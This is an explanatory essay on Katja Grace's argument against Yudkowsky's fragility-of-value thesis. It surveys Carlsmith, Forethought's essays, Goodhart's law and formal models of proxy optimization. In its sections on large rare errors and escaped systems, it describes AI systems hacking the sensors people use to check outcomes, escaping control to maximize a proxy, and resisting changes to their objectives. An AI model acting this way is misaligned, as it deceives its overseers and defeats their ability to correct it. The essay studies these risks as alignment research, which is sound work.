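# "Small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic": Katja Grace's argument against the fragility of value

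## The fragility thesis and Grace's challenge to it

The fragility of value thesis concerns what would happen if a powerful artificial intelligence had values slightly different from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that losing even one of several components of human value would leave the future almost worthless. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubted that this gives much reason to expect an existential catastrophe (the "x-risk" of her title). She argued that an AI trained on human examples might come close to human values, and that this might be good enough.

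It matters who is right because nobody has a method for giving an AI exactly the values that people hold. If every small error ruins the future, an imperfect method is about as bad as none. But if some errors are tolerable, the important question is how large the error will be.

### Two terms

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Someone looking for a flat uses a rough one when she scores each flat for rent, light and the walk to work, weights the scores, and picks the flat with the highest total. The weights reflect her trade-offs, such as how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter walk. If she forgets to score for noise, the flat with the highest total may be too noisy for her.

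Values on reflection are what an agent would value after thinking long and well, rather than what it values now. For example, a man who grew up believing that the suffering of foreigners counts for less may lose that belief after years of travel and argument, and be glad he did. The distinction matters because Yudkowsky is not worried about a future that looks repellent to people today but that they would endorse after thinking it through.

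### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky published his essay on 29 January 2009. The book version, *Value is Fragile* on the site Read the Sequences, begins with its conclusion that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals).

The obvious complaint is that this view is parochial. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him, trade goods he cannot imagine and live lives he could never understand. He expects a dull future if human values are not passed on reliably, and his stock example is a machine that fills the universe with paperclips because it has no other goal. He argues that even the wish for a strange and wonderful future is a human value, and that nothing will bring such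 a future about if no agent with power holds that value.

He then imagines three minds, each with nearly all of human value and one thing missing.

- A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, as far as its reach extends.
- A mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not their connection to anything real, feels that it has made a discovery, found a perfect lover or helped a friend, and does none of these things.
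- A mind that values everything except subjective experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible, since consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

He concludes from these that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but he says explicitly that not every loss would do so. This claim is narrower than the title suggests. The essay does not rule out that an AI with no sense of humor, for example, could still make a future well worth having.

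Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind would not necessarily come to dislike repetition. He starts from a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A newcomer to a town tries several restaurants because any of them might be the best, and after a while keeps going back to the best one found. He argues that most possible utility maximizers would treat everything this way. They would explore for as long as searching was useful, then repeat the best thing found so far. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and he traces this to an accident of natural selection. Exploring helped our ancestors to reproduce, but instead of a wish to reproduce and the intelligence to work out how, they evolved emotions that push toward exploring whether or not it is still useful. A mind with a different history has no reason to share this desire for novelty.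 A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to regret lacking it either, because it judges every action, including any change to itself, by the number of paperclips that result.

This argument is persuasive for the whole range of possible minds. Its implications are less clear for a mind that learned from human behavior, which is hardly a random draw from that range. Grace's doubts begin at about this point.

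Yudkowsky assumes that readers of the essay already know the arguments for the thesis, so he states it as a conclusion without proving it. He says it depends on 75 percent of his earlier blog posts, more than any other statement does, and that summarizing the defenses would take more than a day. Anyone who criticizes the essay by itself may therefore be missing a premise. Grace acknowledges this in passing, but adds that the background he mentions does not sound relevant to her disagreement.

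### The remark about mutated happiness

Many readers have taken a broader lesson from Yudkowsky than "more than one loss would be fatal". In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) puts this lesson roughly as the claim that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to end somewhere worthless or horrible. Extreme optimization here means searching so many options, with so much power, that the search reaches outcomes far from anything familiar. Carlsmith agrees with Grace that lacking a sense of boredom is a rather specific way of being slightly different. But he also quotes a later remark in which Yudkowsky seems to extend the point to many kinds of small change. Yudkowsky says that if you start mutating an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI creates by following the mutated version "falls off rapidly".

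The remark comes from *Complexity of value*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky wrote with some help from others and that was last edited on 14 April 2016, seven years after the essay. The same text appears under the same title on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote at length about AI alignment. Fragility is the last of the page's three propositions, after the claims that human value consists of a large number of independent facts and that no simple principle compresses them.

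The page shows what a specification of happiness would have to contain by describing a programmer who tries to explain happiness to an AI. The AI proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction, a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that nobody could have deduced from the earlier ones.

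According to the page, an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might create 0 percent of the possible value, rather than the 95 percent one might have hoped for. An earlier draft in the edit history of the LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* read "5%, 0%, or negative", which would have allowed for a future worse than an empty one. That older wiki entry makes the same point by noting that dialing nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

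Yudkowsky didn't calculate these figures but uses them to illustrate how steep he thinks the fall is, and he says only that the AI "may" end up at zero. His example is also an odd fit for the word "mutate", since it removes 50 bytes and leaves the rest untouched. In it, he imagines losing the need for a conscious observer, one of the three omissions from 2009. So he asserts fragility under small changes in general but supports it with another example of a missing component.

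The page addresses one possible reply, that an AI could learn values from labeled examples instead of from a programmer's list. Yudkowsky thought this might fail too, because the examples may not contain the distinctions needed to settle all 1,000 bytes. He added that leaving 50 of them ambiguous would be very bad.

The dispute has outlived these pages. When Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, the economist Robin Hanson answered the same day. In his paraphrase, the book's core arguments include the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other settings. Hanson (2025) called his response *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*

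### Grace's list of gaps

Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that tries to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions. MIRI houses it, though she describes the two as pretty separate, so this is to some extent an argument among neighbors. Her post appeared on the AI Impacts site on 31 August 2022 and on the forum LessWrong on 14 October. It begins by reconstructing the case for existential risk in three steps:

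1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals may become more consistent about it over time.
2. The outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

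The fragility thesis appears in the second step of the argument, in a premise Grace labels II.1, which states that finding goals that are both useful and not "extinction-level bad" looks hard. Nobody knows how to point an AI at human goals, and goals that diverge from ours seem likely to conflict intensely with ours, for two reasons.

One reason is that most goals give an agent some reason to control everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have to compete for it. The other reason is fragility. As Grace states the claim, even an AI whose values are "similar" to ours will "generally" bring about a future with almost nothing good in it.

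The case needs both rivalry over resources and fragility. Rivalry explains why an AI would try to take control. Fragility is needed to rule out the possibility that the AI would then do very nearly what people would have wanted on reflection, which would not produce anything like an empty universe. Fragility also supports premise II.3, which says that training tends to produce goals other than the intended ones. Grace's outline refers back to II.1 to explain why such goals would probably be fatal. The remaining premise, II.2, does not depend on fragility, because it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later, such as Grace's example, "maximize company revenue."

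The 2009 essay claims that any one of several particular losses would be fatal, but an AI could differ from us in many ways without suffering any of them. The claim in II.1 that similar values "generally" lead to nothing of value therefore needs further support, either from the stronger remark about mutation or from some reason to expect that training will produce one of the fatal losses.

Grace calls her objections gaps, and says that they may be fillable or may already have been filled in writing she has not read. She might even think that some can probably be filled, though she doesn't know how. The post was a step toward a set of reference pages on arguments for and against AI risk, and she says it is not an attempt at a literature review. After each gap she sketches what the world might look like if the gap mattered, which makes her objections easier to check against events than most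 writing of this kind.

Three linked passages deal with II.1:

- *Small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic*: people differ from one another in their values even on reflection, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse in expectation than a future run by other people.
- *Differences between AI and human values may be small*: an AI trained to have human-like goals will miss them by some distance, which she calls d, and d may be very small unless training produces a system that only pretends to share the goals.
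- *Maybe value isn't fragile*: leaving a whole component out of human values, like leaving the nose off a face, is not the kind of mistake that machine learning tends to make.

Grace's objections turn a yes-or-no premise into a comparison between how far an AI's values will be from ours and how far they can be before the loss becomes catastrophic. She does not claim to know either distance. She says explicitly that nobody knows how close is close enough, and argues that the case for doom needs an answer. Her passage on fragility discusses the boredom example from 2009 but not the mutation remark, which would count against her more directly if true.

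### What Grace said in 2023

Grace had been asking about this for some time before the post; LessWrong lists a piece by her from about 2019 titled "But exactly how complex and fragile?" In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she repeated two of the three points: that systems trained on many examples tend to get subtle things right, and that a missing component is the wrong kind of error to expect from them. Only one of the hosts, Fin, raised the remaining point, remarking that people's values differ a good deal and all seem roughly fine. Grace neither took it up nor withdrew it. Of the steps in the case for risk, she felt "most hopeful" about the claim that AI goals will be bad.

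She was less sure about fragility, which she called the part of the argument she was "particularly confused about", and she added that she might be misunderstanding what others meant. In the old stories, a genie grants a badly worded wish and the wisher dies as a result. She offered a new comparison for an AI that learns from examples, likening it to a genie that has watched you make many good trips to a café and then repeats one.

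Grace also made a partial concession in the interview. The other host, Luca, pointed out that a system can behave sensibly in ordinary use and still produce something bizarre when it maximizes its own criterion. Grace at first could not see why this mattered, since people would go on using the sensible outputs. When he described a system that escapes human control and then starts to maximize, she said she could see how that would be concerning. Her objection therefore still holds for systems whose outputs people can check and reject, but it is considerably weaker for an AI that nobody can stop.

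Grace said in Hear This Idea that none of the counterarguments decisively refuted the case. When she last put numbers on it, her estimate was about a 19 percent chance that the world would be destroyed. She thought her estimate had perhaps risen since, though that might just have been "visceral fear" at what people do on Twitter.

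## How different can values be before the future is lost?

Grace begins the first of her three passages by saying that two people who thought about their values for as long as they liked would arguably still disagree somewhat. If so, human values form a region in the space of possible values, with each person at a different point in it. An AI whose values differ slightly from yours may still be inside that region.

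Grace then argues that a future in which an AI with values inside the region decides what happens in the long run should be no worse for you, in expectation, than one in which people other than you decide. Most people already expect roughly the second future.

One person's possible values may also cover a range, because the values you end up with after long reflection could depend on accidents, such as which argument you heard first. A slightly misaligned AI might then have exactly the values you would have reached if those accidents had gone differently.

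Grace concludes that some divergence is "probably broadly fine", meaning no worse than what you should expect without AI. She therefore thinks that anyone arguing for doom has to specify how close an AI's values need to be to human values, and cannot rely on the fact that nobody can align an AI perfectly.

Grace adds in a note that the tolerance may differ between directions and could be zero in some. Perhaps an AI could care much less about music than people do and cause only a modest loss, while any error about which beings are conscious would be catastrophic. So she can accept Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that a few particular losses would ruin everything, but not the stronger claim that almost any small change would.

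### No worse than other people

A future that is no worse than one run by other people could still be very bad. Grace acknowledges this in a parenthesis and gives two conditions under which the loss would be huge. The first is that you would consider a future shaped by your own values vastly better than one shaped by another person's. The second is that you expected a small share of the future and will now get much less.

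An example with made-up numbers shows why both are needed. Suppose a universe used entirely as you wish is worth 1 to you, and that without AI you would have controlled a thousandth of it.

- If other people's use of the universe is worth half as much to you as your own, a human future is worth about 0.5. A future run by an AI inside the human region is also worth about 0.5, and the loss of your share hardly matters.
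- If other people's use is worth only a ten-thousandth as much, a human future is worth about 0.0011, nearly all of it from your own small share. An AI that takes everything leaves you with 0.0001, so you lose about ten elevenths of a future that was already poor.

Grace finds it non-obvious that these conditions hold. Anyone who thinks they do, she adds, should worry about more general problems than AI.

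The human region includes Stalin's values as well as your neighbor's, so Grace's "in expectation" comparison also assumes that the AI is no more likely to land in the bad parts of the region than the people who would otherwise be in charge. The number of agents deciding matters too. Most people who expect a human future imagine millions of people who restrain one another. One person picked at random and given total power would be much more frightening, and a single AI with human-like values and no rivals is more like that person than like the millions.

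### What incentives can do

Grace also describes a wider region, where values differ from ours but incentives can reliably keep behavior in line with what we value. Particularly evil people mostly don't do very objectionable things, because doing so isn't in their interests. An AI with values that no human holds might behave well for the same reason. She thinks this region is probably smaller for more capable creatures, though it would still exist.

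The incentives that make agents behave well could become very weak. Police deter a thief because they are stronger than he is, and a merchant keeps his word because he wants to trade again. Both incentives weaken as an agent becomes more powerful than the people around it. On Yudkowsky's model, as Carlsmith describes it, AIs will be so much more powerful than humans that we will have almost nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend ourselves. The AIs might then strike bargains with one another and leave us out. Incentives therefore offer more reassurance about the period when people can still reward and punish AI systems than about the long-run future.

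### Would other people ruin the future too?

Carlsmith also starts from the differences between people, but he uses them to test the fragility thesis. The theoretical argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but diverge when a powerful optimizer searches far beyond them. This argument isn't specific to machines, so if it implies that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would be catastrophic, it seems to imply the same about your neighbor if he had the same power. Carlsmith asks whether most humans are then "paperclippers" relative to each other.

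His best example is a pair of moral theories. Classical utilitarians want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want above all to reduce suffering. People who hold these theories have the same kind of brain, think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. Today both might give money to the same campaign against factory farming. If they controlled the whole universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would want it empty, so that it contained no suffering.

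Carlsmith suspects there are finer splits as well. On reflection, classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which kind of pleasure is best, and each faction might think the others were wasting the universe. Some of Carlsmith's friends would even accept futures that Yudkowsky presents as disasters, such as endless repetition of the best experience or perfect experiences inside a machine.

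Grace's point about a single person is less comforting if value is fragile, because a version of you who had read a different book would then ruin the future by your present standards. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the conclusion that only you at this exact moment are fit to rule, since even indigestion or a documentary could change your values. He does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks that a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

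If you are confident that a decent stranger with great power would create a good future, the comparison gives you a reason to doubt that small differences in values are generally ruinous. Someone already confident that such differences are generally ruinous could instead take it as a reason to fear the stranger.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a 2024 wiki page written primarily by Grace, sets out the second possibility. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty now. With much more control, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. Advanced AI could give some person or group that much control, and the result could be catastrophic by most other people's standards even if the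 AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

The page lists one counterargument, that humans might substantially agree after extensive reflection. That would remove the danger from powerful humans, but it would also shrink the region of human values in Grace's argument toward a point. She can't assume lasting disagreement to argue that an imperfect AI's values could fall within that region, then drop the assumption when the imperfect agent is a person.

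A defender of fragility can reply that people are much closer to one another than an AI would be to any of them, since they share bodies, genes and ways of learning a culture. Carlsmith grants this but asks how much closer they have to be, which is the question Grace leaves unanswered, applied to humans.

### Disagreement after reflection

Your neighbor's ideal future is worthless to you only if two claims, which are easy to confuse, are both true. The first is that people who start with slightly different values will still differ after reflection. The second is fragility, the claim that such differences are ruinous once someone optimizes hard for either set of values. If everyone converged on the same values, fragility would do no harm among humans, because there would be no difference left to magnify. If people never converged but fragility were false, they would build different futures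 and be fairly content with each other's.

Carlsmith calls convergence a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, one of Grace's interviewers on Hear This Idea, gives reasons to doubt it. They argue that present agreement is weak evidence of convergence, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

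### Putting a number on the distance

Two readers who went through Grace's post together considered a way to measure d, the distance between an AI's values and ours. Imagine an all-powerful agent with your utility function, U, that arranges the universe in the way that scores highest on U. Then imagine an equally powerful agent with a different function, V, that does the same for V. Score both universes by U and subtract:

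d = U(the best universe according to U) − U(the best universe according to V)

Both readers expected d to be very large even between the two of them, though perhaps smaller than between either one and a stranger. One doubted that a single number could describe a difference in values. He argued that any two materially different sets of values will differ a lot about some possible world, even if that world is unlikely.

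This definition is about what happens under total control, so two people can agree about nearly every choice they will ever face and still be far apart. The distance can also depend on whose values are used to measure it. Carlsmith's two camps want very different things, but only one would lose much if the other took control. A classical utilitarian loses everything if a negative utilitarian empties the universe, but a negative utilitarian who cares only about suffering loses almost nothing if a classical utilitarian fills it with pure bliss, since that universe contains no suffering.

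The word "large" also needs a scale, because utility functions have no natural unit. Setting the scale requires assigning values to two outcomes, such as 0 to extinction and 1 to an excellent future.

### How narrow is the target?

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses a scale of this kind. It assigns a value of 1 to a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which means you would rather have that future for certain than toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction.

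Moorhouse and MacAskill test this standard on what they call common-sense utopia. In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that such a world could still miss most of the value that was possible because of a single flaw, which its inhabitants might never notice. The world could be far too small, or its inhabitants could treat digital minds badly or pursue the wrong idea of what makes a life go well.

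They model the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product halves with every factor added, so with five factors it is about 0.03. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors and 0.03 on a sixth averages 0.78 across the six, but its value is only 0.02.

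The woman choosing a flat added her scores, so low rent could offset a bad score for light. If scores are multiplied instead, nothing makes up for a factor near zero, as in Yudkowsky's examples of a missing component. But the effect of small errors depends on how many factors there are. If an AI gets every factor 95 percent right, five factors leave 77 percent of the value and a hundred leave less than 1 percent. So even someone who accepts the multiplicative model needs to know roughly how many independent things matter before concluding that small errors are ruinous.

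The model leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series the essay belongs to, calls this a major mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through moral views one type at a time. They call a view "fussy" if very few likely futures count as mostly great on it, and "easygoing" if many do. Most views turn out to be fussy:

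- **Value grows in proportion to resources.** About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilization that fills only the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of what was possible.
- **Value has a ceiling, and good and bad things count separately.** Suppose that one happy solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit. If bad things count equally, one miserable solar system among 10²² gets more than halfway to the lower limit, and the total falls below 0.5.
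- **Value has a low ceiling, and good things can cancel bad ones first.** This view is probably easygoing, but the essay finds it implausible. A tiny change in the balance of good and bad could move a future from worthless to near-best.

These results support a weaker claim than the fragility thesis, because a future can fall far short of mostly great and still contain an enormous amount of good. In an illustrative table, Forethought gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on views that put a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't. Someone who held the view without a ceiling would give up that utopia for a gamble with two chances in 10,000 of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Few people would accept that trade, or agree that a universe with a hundred billion happy people is about as bad as an empty one, which the case for doom requires.

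### Would many agents help?

So far the comparison has mostly assumed that one agent gets the whole universe. Carlsmith thinks much of the fear comes from this assumption, and that the alignment problem starts to look like a problem about the balance of power. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly by making sure nobody becomes dictator. A reader replying to his essay argues against the fear from ordinary life. If adding powerful agents with different values made you worse off, population growth would be a threat, yet the reader doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. This is a fair point about a world in which people trade and keep each other in check, but it is little evidence of what any of them would do with a galaxy.

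Carlsmith doubts that having more AIs would help by itself. If one AI wants paperclips, adding others that want staples and thumbtacks makes the future more varied but no better. Some of the power has to belong to agents who care about something good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the rest, and both would get nearly everything they want. But this works only if someone holds the minority's values and has something to bargain with. Extortion could also spoil the arrangement, since an agent might demand resources by threatening to create whatever another agent most hates.

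Similar values can even make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but favor different gods. Each has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist, who wants something else, than from trading with the other. The same could be true of an AI that had learned almost the right idea of happiness. It would want the same galaxies as we do, for a slightly different purpose, so we might have little to trade.

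MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. If that is about right, "no worse than what you should otherwise expect" is a low standard for an AI to meet.

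## When a small error in an objective causes a large loss

Each of Yudkowsky's 2009 examples completely removes a component of human value, such as the dislike of boredom. Grace thinks they show only that value can't survive having a component "moved to zero", which she finds an odd meaning for "fragile". She thinks they show little about smaller errors, which are the kind she expects from an AI that has learned from a great deal of data.

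A calculation shows how much the two kinds of error can differ. Suppose an AI splits 100 units of resources between two things people care about, giving x to one and y to the other, and the true value of the split is √(xy). The best split is 50 units each, which has a value of 50.

- An AI with slightly wrong weights maximizes x^0.55·y^0.45. It chooses 55 and 45, which is worth 49.75, so people lose 0.5 percent.
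- An AI that ignores y puts all 100 units into x. The result is worth 0.

Between these two cases, the loss grows slowly at first and then quickly. It is 2 percent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, 40 percent with 0.9 and 0.1, and 80 percent with 0.99 and 0.01. Small errors lose little because, close to the best split, moving a unit from y to x gains almost as much as it loses. Grace is therefore right about small errors in the weights, as is Yudkowsky about a missing component, at least when the components multiply. If the true value were x + y, ignoring y would lose nothing.

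### When every error is small

Two alignment researchers who replied to Grace in October 2022 agreed with her about one class of errors, and the point is easy to prove. Call the objective an AI actually pursues a proxy when it stands in for what people really want. Regret is how much true value people lose when the AI chooses what the proxy ranks best instead of what is truly best. Let U be the true utility function and U′ the proxy, and suppose that |U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every possible state of the world s. If s* is the best state according to U, and s′ the best according to U′, then

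U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because s′ has the highest proxy score. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. If an AI scores every possible future within 1 point of its true value on a 100-point scale, the future it chooses will be at most 2 points worse than the best, however hard it searches.

This is a worst case, and the real loss is often much smaller. In the example with the slightly wrong weights, the two formulas never differ by more than about 3.5, so the bound allows a loss of 7, but the actual loss is 0.25.

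The bound requires the error to be small in every state, including states nobody has seen or imagined, so no set of training examples can confirm that the requirement is met.

### Rare errors that are very large

The same two researchers expect a different kind of error, which is tiny in familiar cases but huge in a few others. In their main example, an AI hacks all the sensors that people use to check on the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward function trained on human ratings may be basically correct in normal situations and still give this outcome a high score, because the raters see only what the sensors display.

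More ratings wouldn't fix this. The researchers argue that even a perfect prediction of how people would answer any comparison would be unsafe to optimize, because the answers would be wrong whenever people were fooled. The AI might even know that it isn't doing what people want. The researchers think ordinary differences among humans are much closer to the harmless kind of error, since presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they learned about them.

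An objective with a low average error can still cause a large loss. Suppose there are a million options, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 100. A proxy objective scores all of them correctly except one worthless option, which it scores at 1,000. Its average error is 0.001. Someone who picks an option at random will almost certainly avoid the bad one, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring option will always choose it, and get a value of 0 when 100 was available.

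This answers a request Grace made in her post. She did not know how to describe a utility function that was close enough to a human one for an AI to have it after training, yet was still "an absolute disaster". She asked whether people meant an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. She also asked whether the AI might see how rarely we act, conclude that we want everything to stay as it is, and crush any attempt at improvement.

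A utility function that counts hacked sensors as success fits her description better than any of these. It could match a human's judgments about justice, satisfaction and joy in every situation that comes up in training. Whether it is "close" to human values depends on whether you measure its average error over ordinary situations, which is very small, or its largest error anywhere, which is very large. Training mostly reduces the average error, while a maximizer exposes people to the largest. The example shows that a disaster need not come from a slightly wrong concept of justice, though it doesn't establish how often training produces such a function.

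Yudkowsky now puts more weight on this kind of error. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in a 2025 essay, he says his book with Soares doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis because current technology is too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get some terms of the utility function roughly right on its training data, but he expects the maxima outside that data to be very far from where its makers hoped.

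### How hard the AI searches

The toy example has two extreme cases, picking an option at random and searching through every option. The table shows the cases in between, where an AI examines a random sample of options and takes the one with the highest score.

| Options examined | Chance of meeting the bad one | Average true value of the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.0 |
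| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 90.0 |
| 1,000,000 | certain | 0.0 |

More search helps at first. Past about a thousand options, searching further gains almost nothing, and the growing chance of finding the bad option outweighs that small gain.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a small exact model with the same pattern. Its proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. True reward starts at about 0.31, climbs to about 0.68 as the system selects harder for the proxy, and then falls toward 0.10. A weaker method, which can shift the outputs only within fixed limits, ends at 0.60. But the weaker method ends at about 0.04 with a second proxy, whose largest error is the same size (0.9) but concerns an output that is already common. Limiting the search thus protects against errors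 about rare outputs, but not against a large error about a common one.

### Extremal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished several mechanisms behind this in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In one of them, extremal Goodhart, a proxy that tracks true value in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it at the extremes.

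His example is height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Selecting for height is therefore a sensible way to find a player, but it fails badly when taken to the extreme.

Garrabrant contrasts extremal Goodhart with a milder effect, regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the true value plus some noise. The option with the highest score is then probably overrated, since a high score is partly luck, but it is still the best bet. Choosing it leads to disappointment rather than ruin, so the argument for doom depends on extremal Goodhart.

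*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives two causes of extremal Goodhart. One is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line that may fit a curve well over the range where someone has data but go badly wrong beyond it. The other is a change of regime, where even a correct account of the familiar range stops applying outside it. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for but read too low in a hurricane. The hacked sensors are also a change of regime, because good readings go with good outcomes until something can control the readings directly.

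The change can also be abrupt. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that an optimizer may behave very differently in a new context with little or no warning. Someone who tested the AI in the table with 10, 100 and 1,000 options would see better results each time.

Language models provide a real example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers optimized answers against a learned reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" model. The gold score rose and then fell, and the paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models were more robust, which somewhat supports Grace's view that better learning shrinks the problem.

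### When errors have heavy tails

The size of the loss depends largely on how common very large errors are. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy tail, and a few people have many thousands of times the average. If a proxy's errors are distributed like height, an option usually needs real merit to get the top score, but if they are distributed like wealth, the top score may come almost entirely from error.

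El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the error's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the proxy further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. When both have light tails, the kind of effect stays the same. But they construct a case with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal in which optimizing the proxy too far does harm.

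One standard precaution is to penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains why this can fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose a model behaves normally except that, one time in a million, it produces an output that the proxy scores at a billion. That adds 1,000 to its average score, and the penalty stays small because the behavior has hardly changed. According to the paper, many other policies also score well, and training could instead find one that improves true quality. A bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents this particular failure. A bound would not help the maximizer in the toy example, though, because an undeserved score of 101 would have done as much damage as one of 1,000.

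### What happens to the things an AI ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is the best-known formal treatment of an objective with a missing component. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and increases that proxy as much as it can.

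Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

This may not be a disaster. The second theorem gives conditions under which it becomes one:

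- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for people. This holds, for example, when each attribute becomes steadily less valuable relative to its cost as people get more of it, under some further assumptions.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough.

The robot then ends up below any given level of utility if the lowest possible value of that attribute is low enough, whichever optimization method it uses.

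Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, total utility rises at first and then falls below where it started.

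With these numbers, though, the loss is limited. The best total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Ignoring half of what people care about therefore loses about 29 percent of the value. The loss is total in the √(xy) example because the two quantities are multiplied, and unlimited in the theorem because an ignored attribute can keep getting worse. So omitting a component is catastrophic only under particular assumptions about how values combine and how bad each attribute can get.

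In the model, people can also avoid a large loss in two ways. One is to require the robot to leave the ignored attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The other is to keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment, which works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. These remedies fit the AI Grace had in mind in her 2023 interview, whose outputs people can check and reject, but they don't help with an AI that has escaped control.

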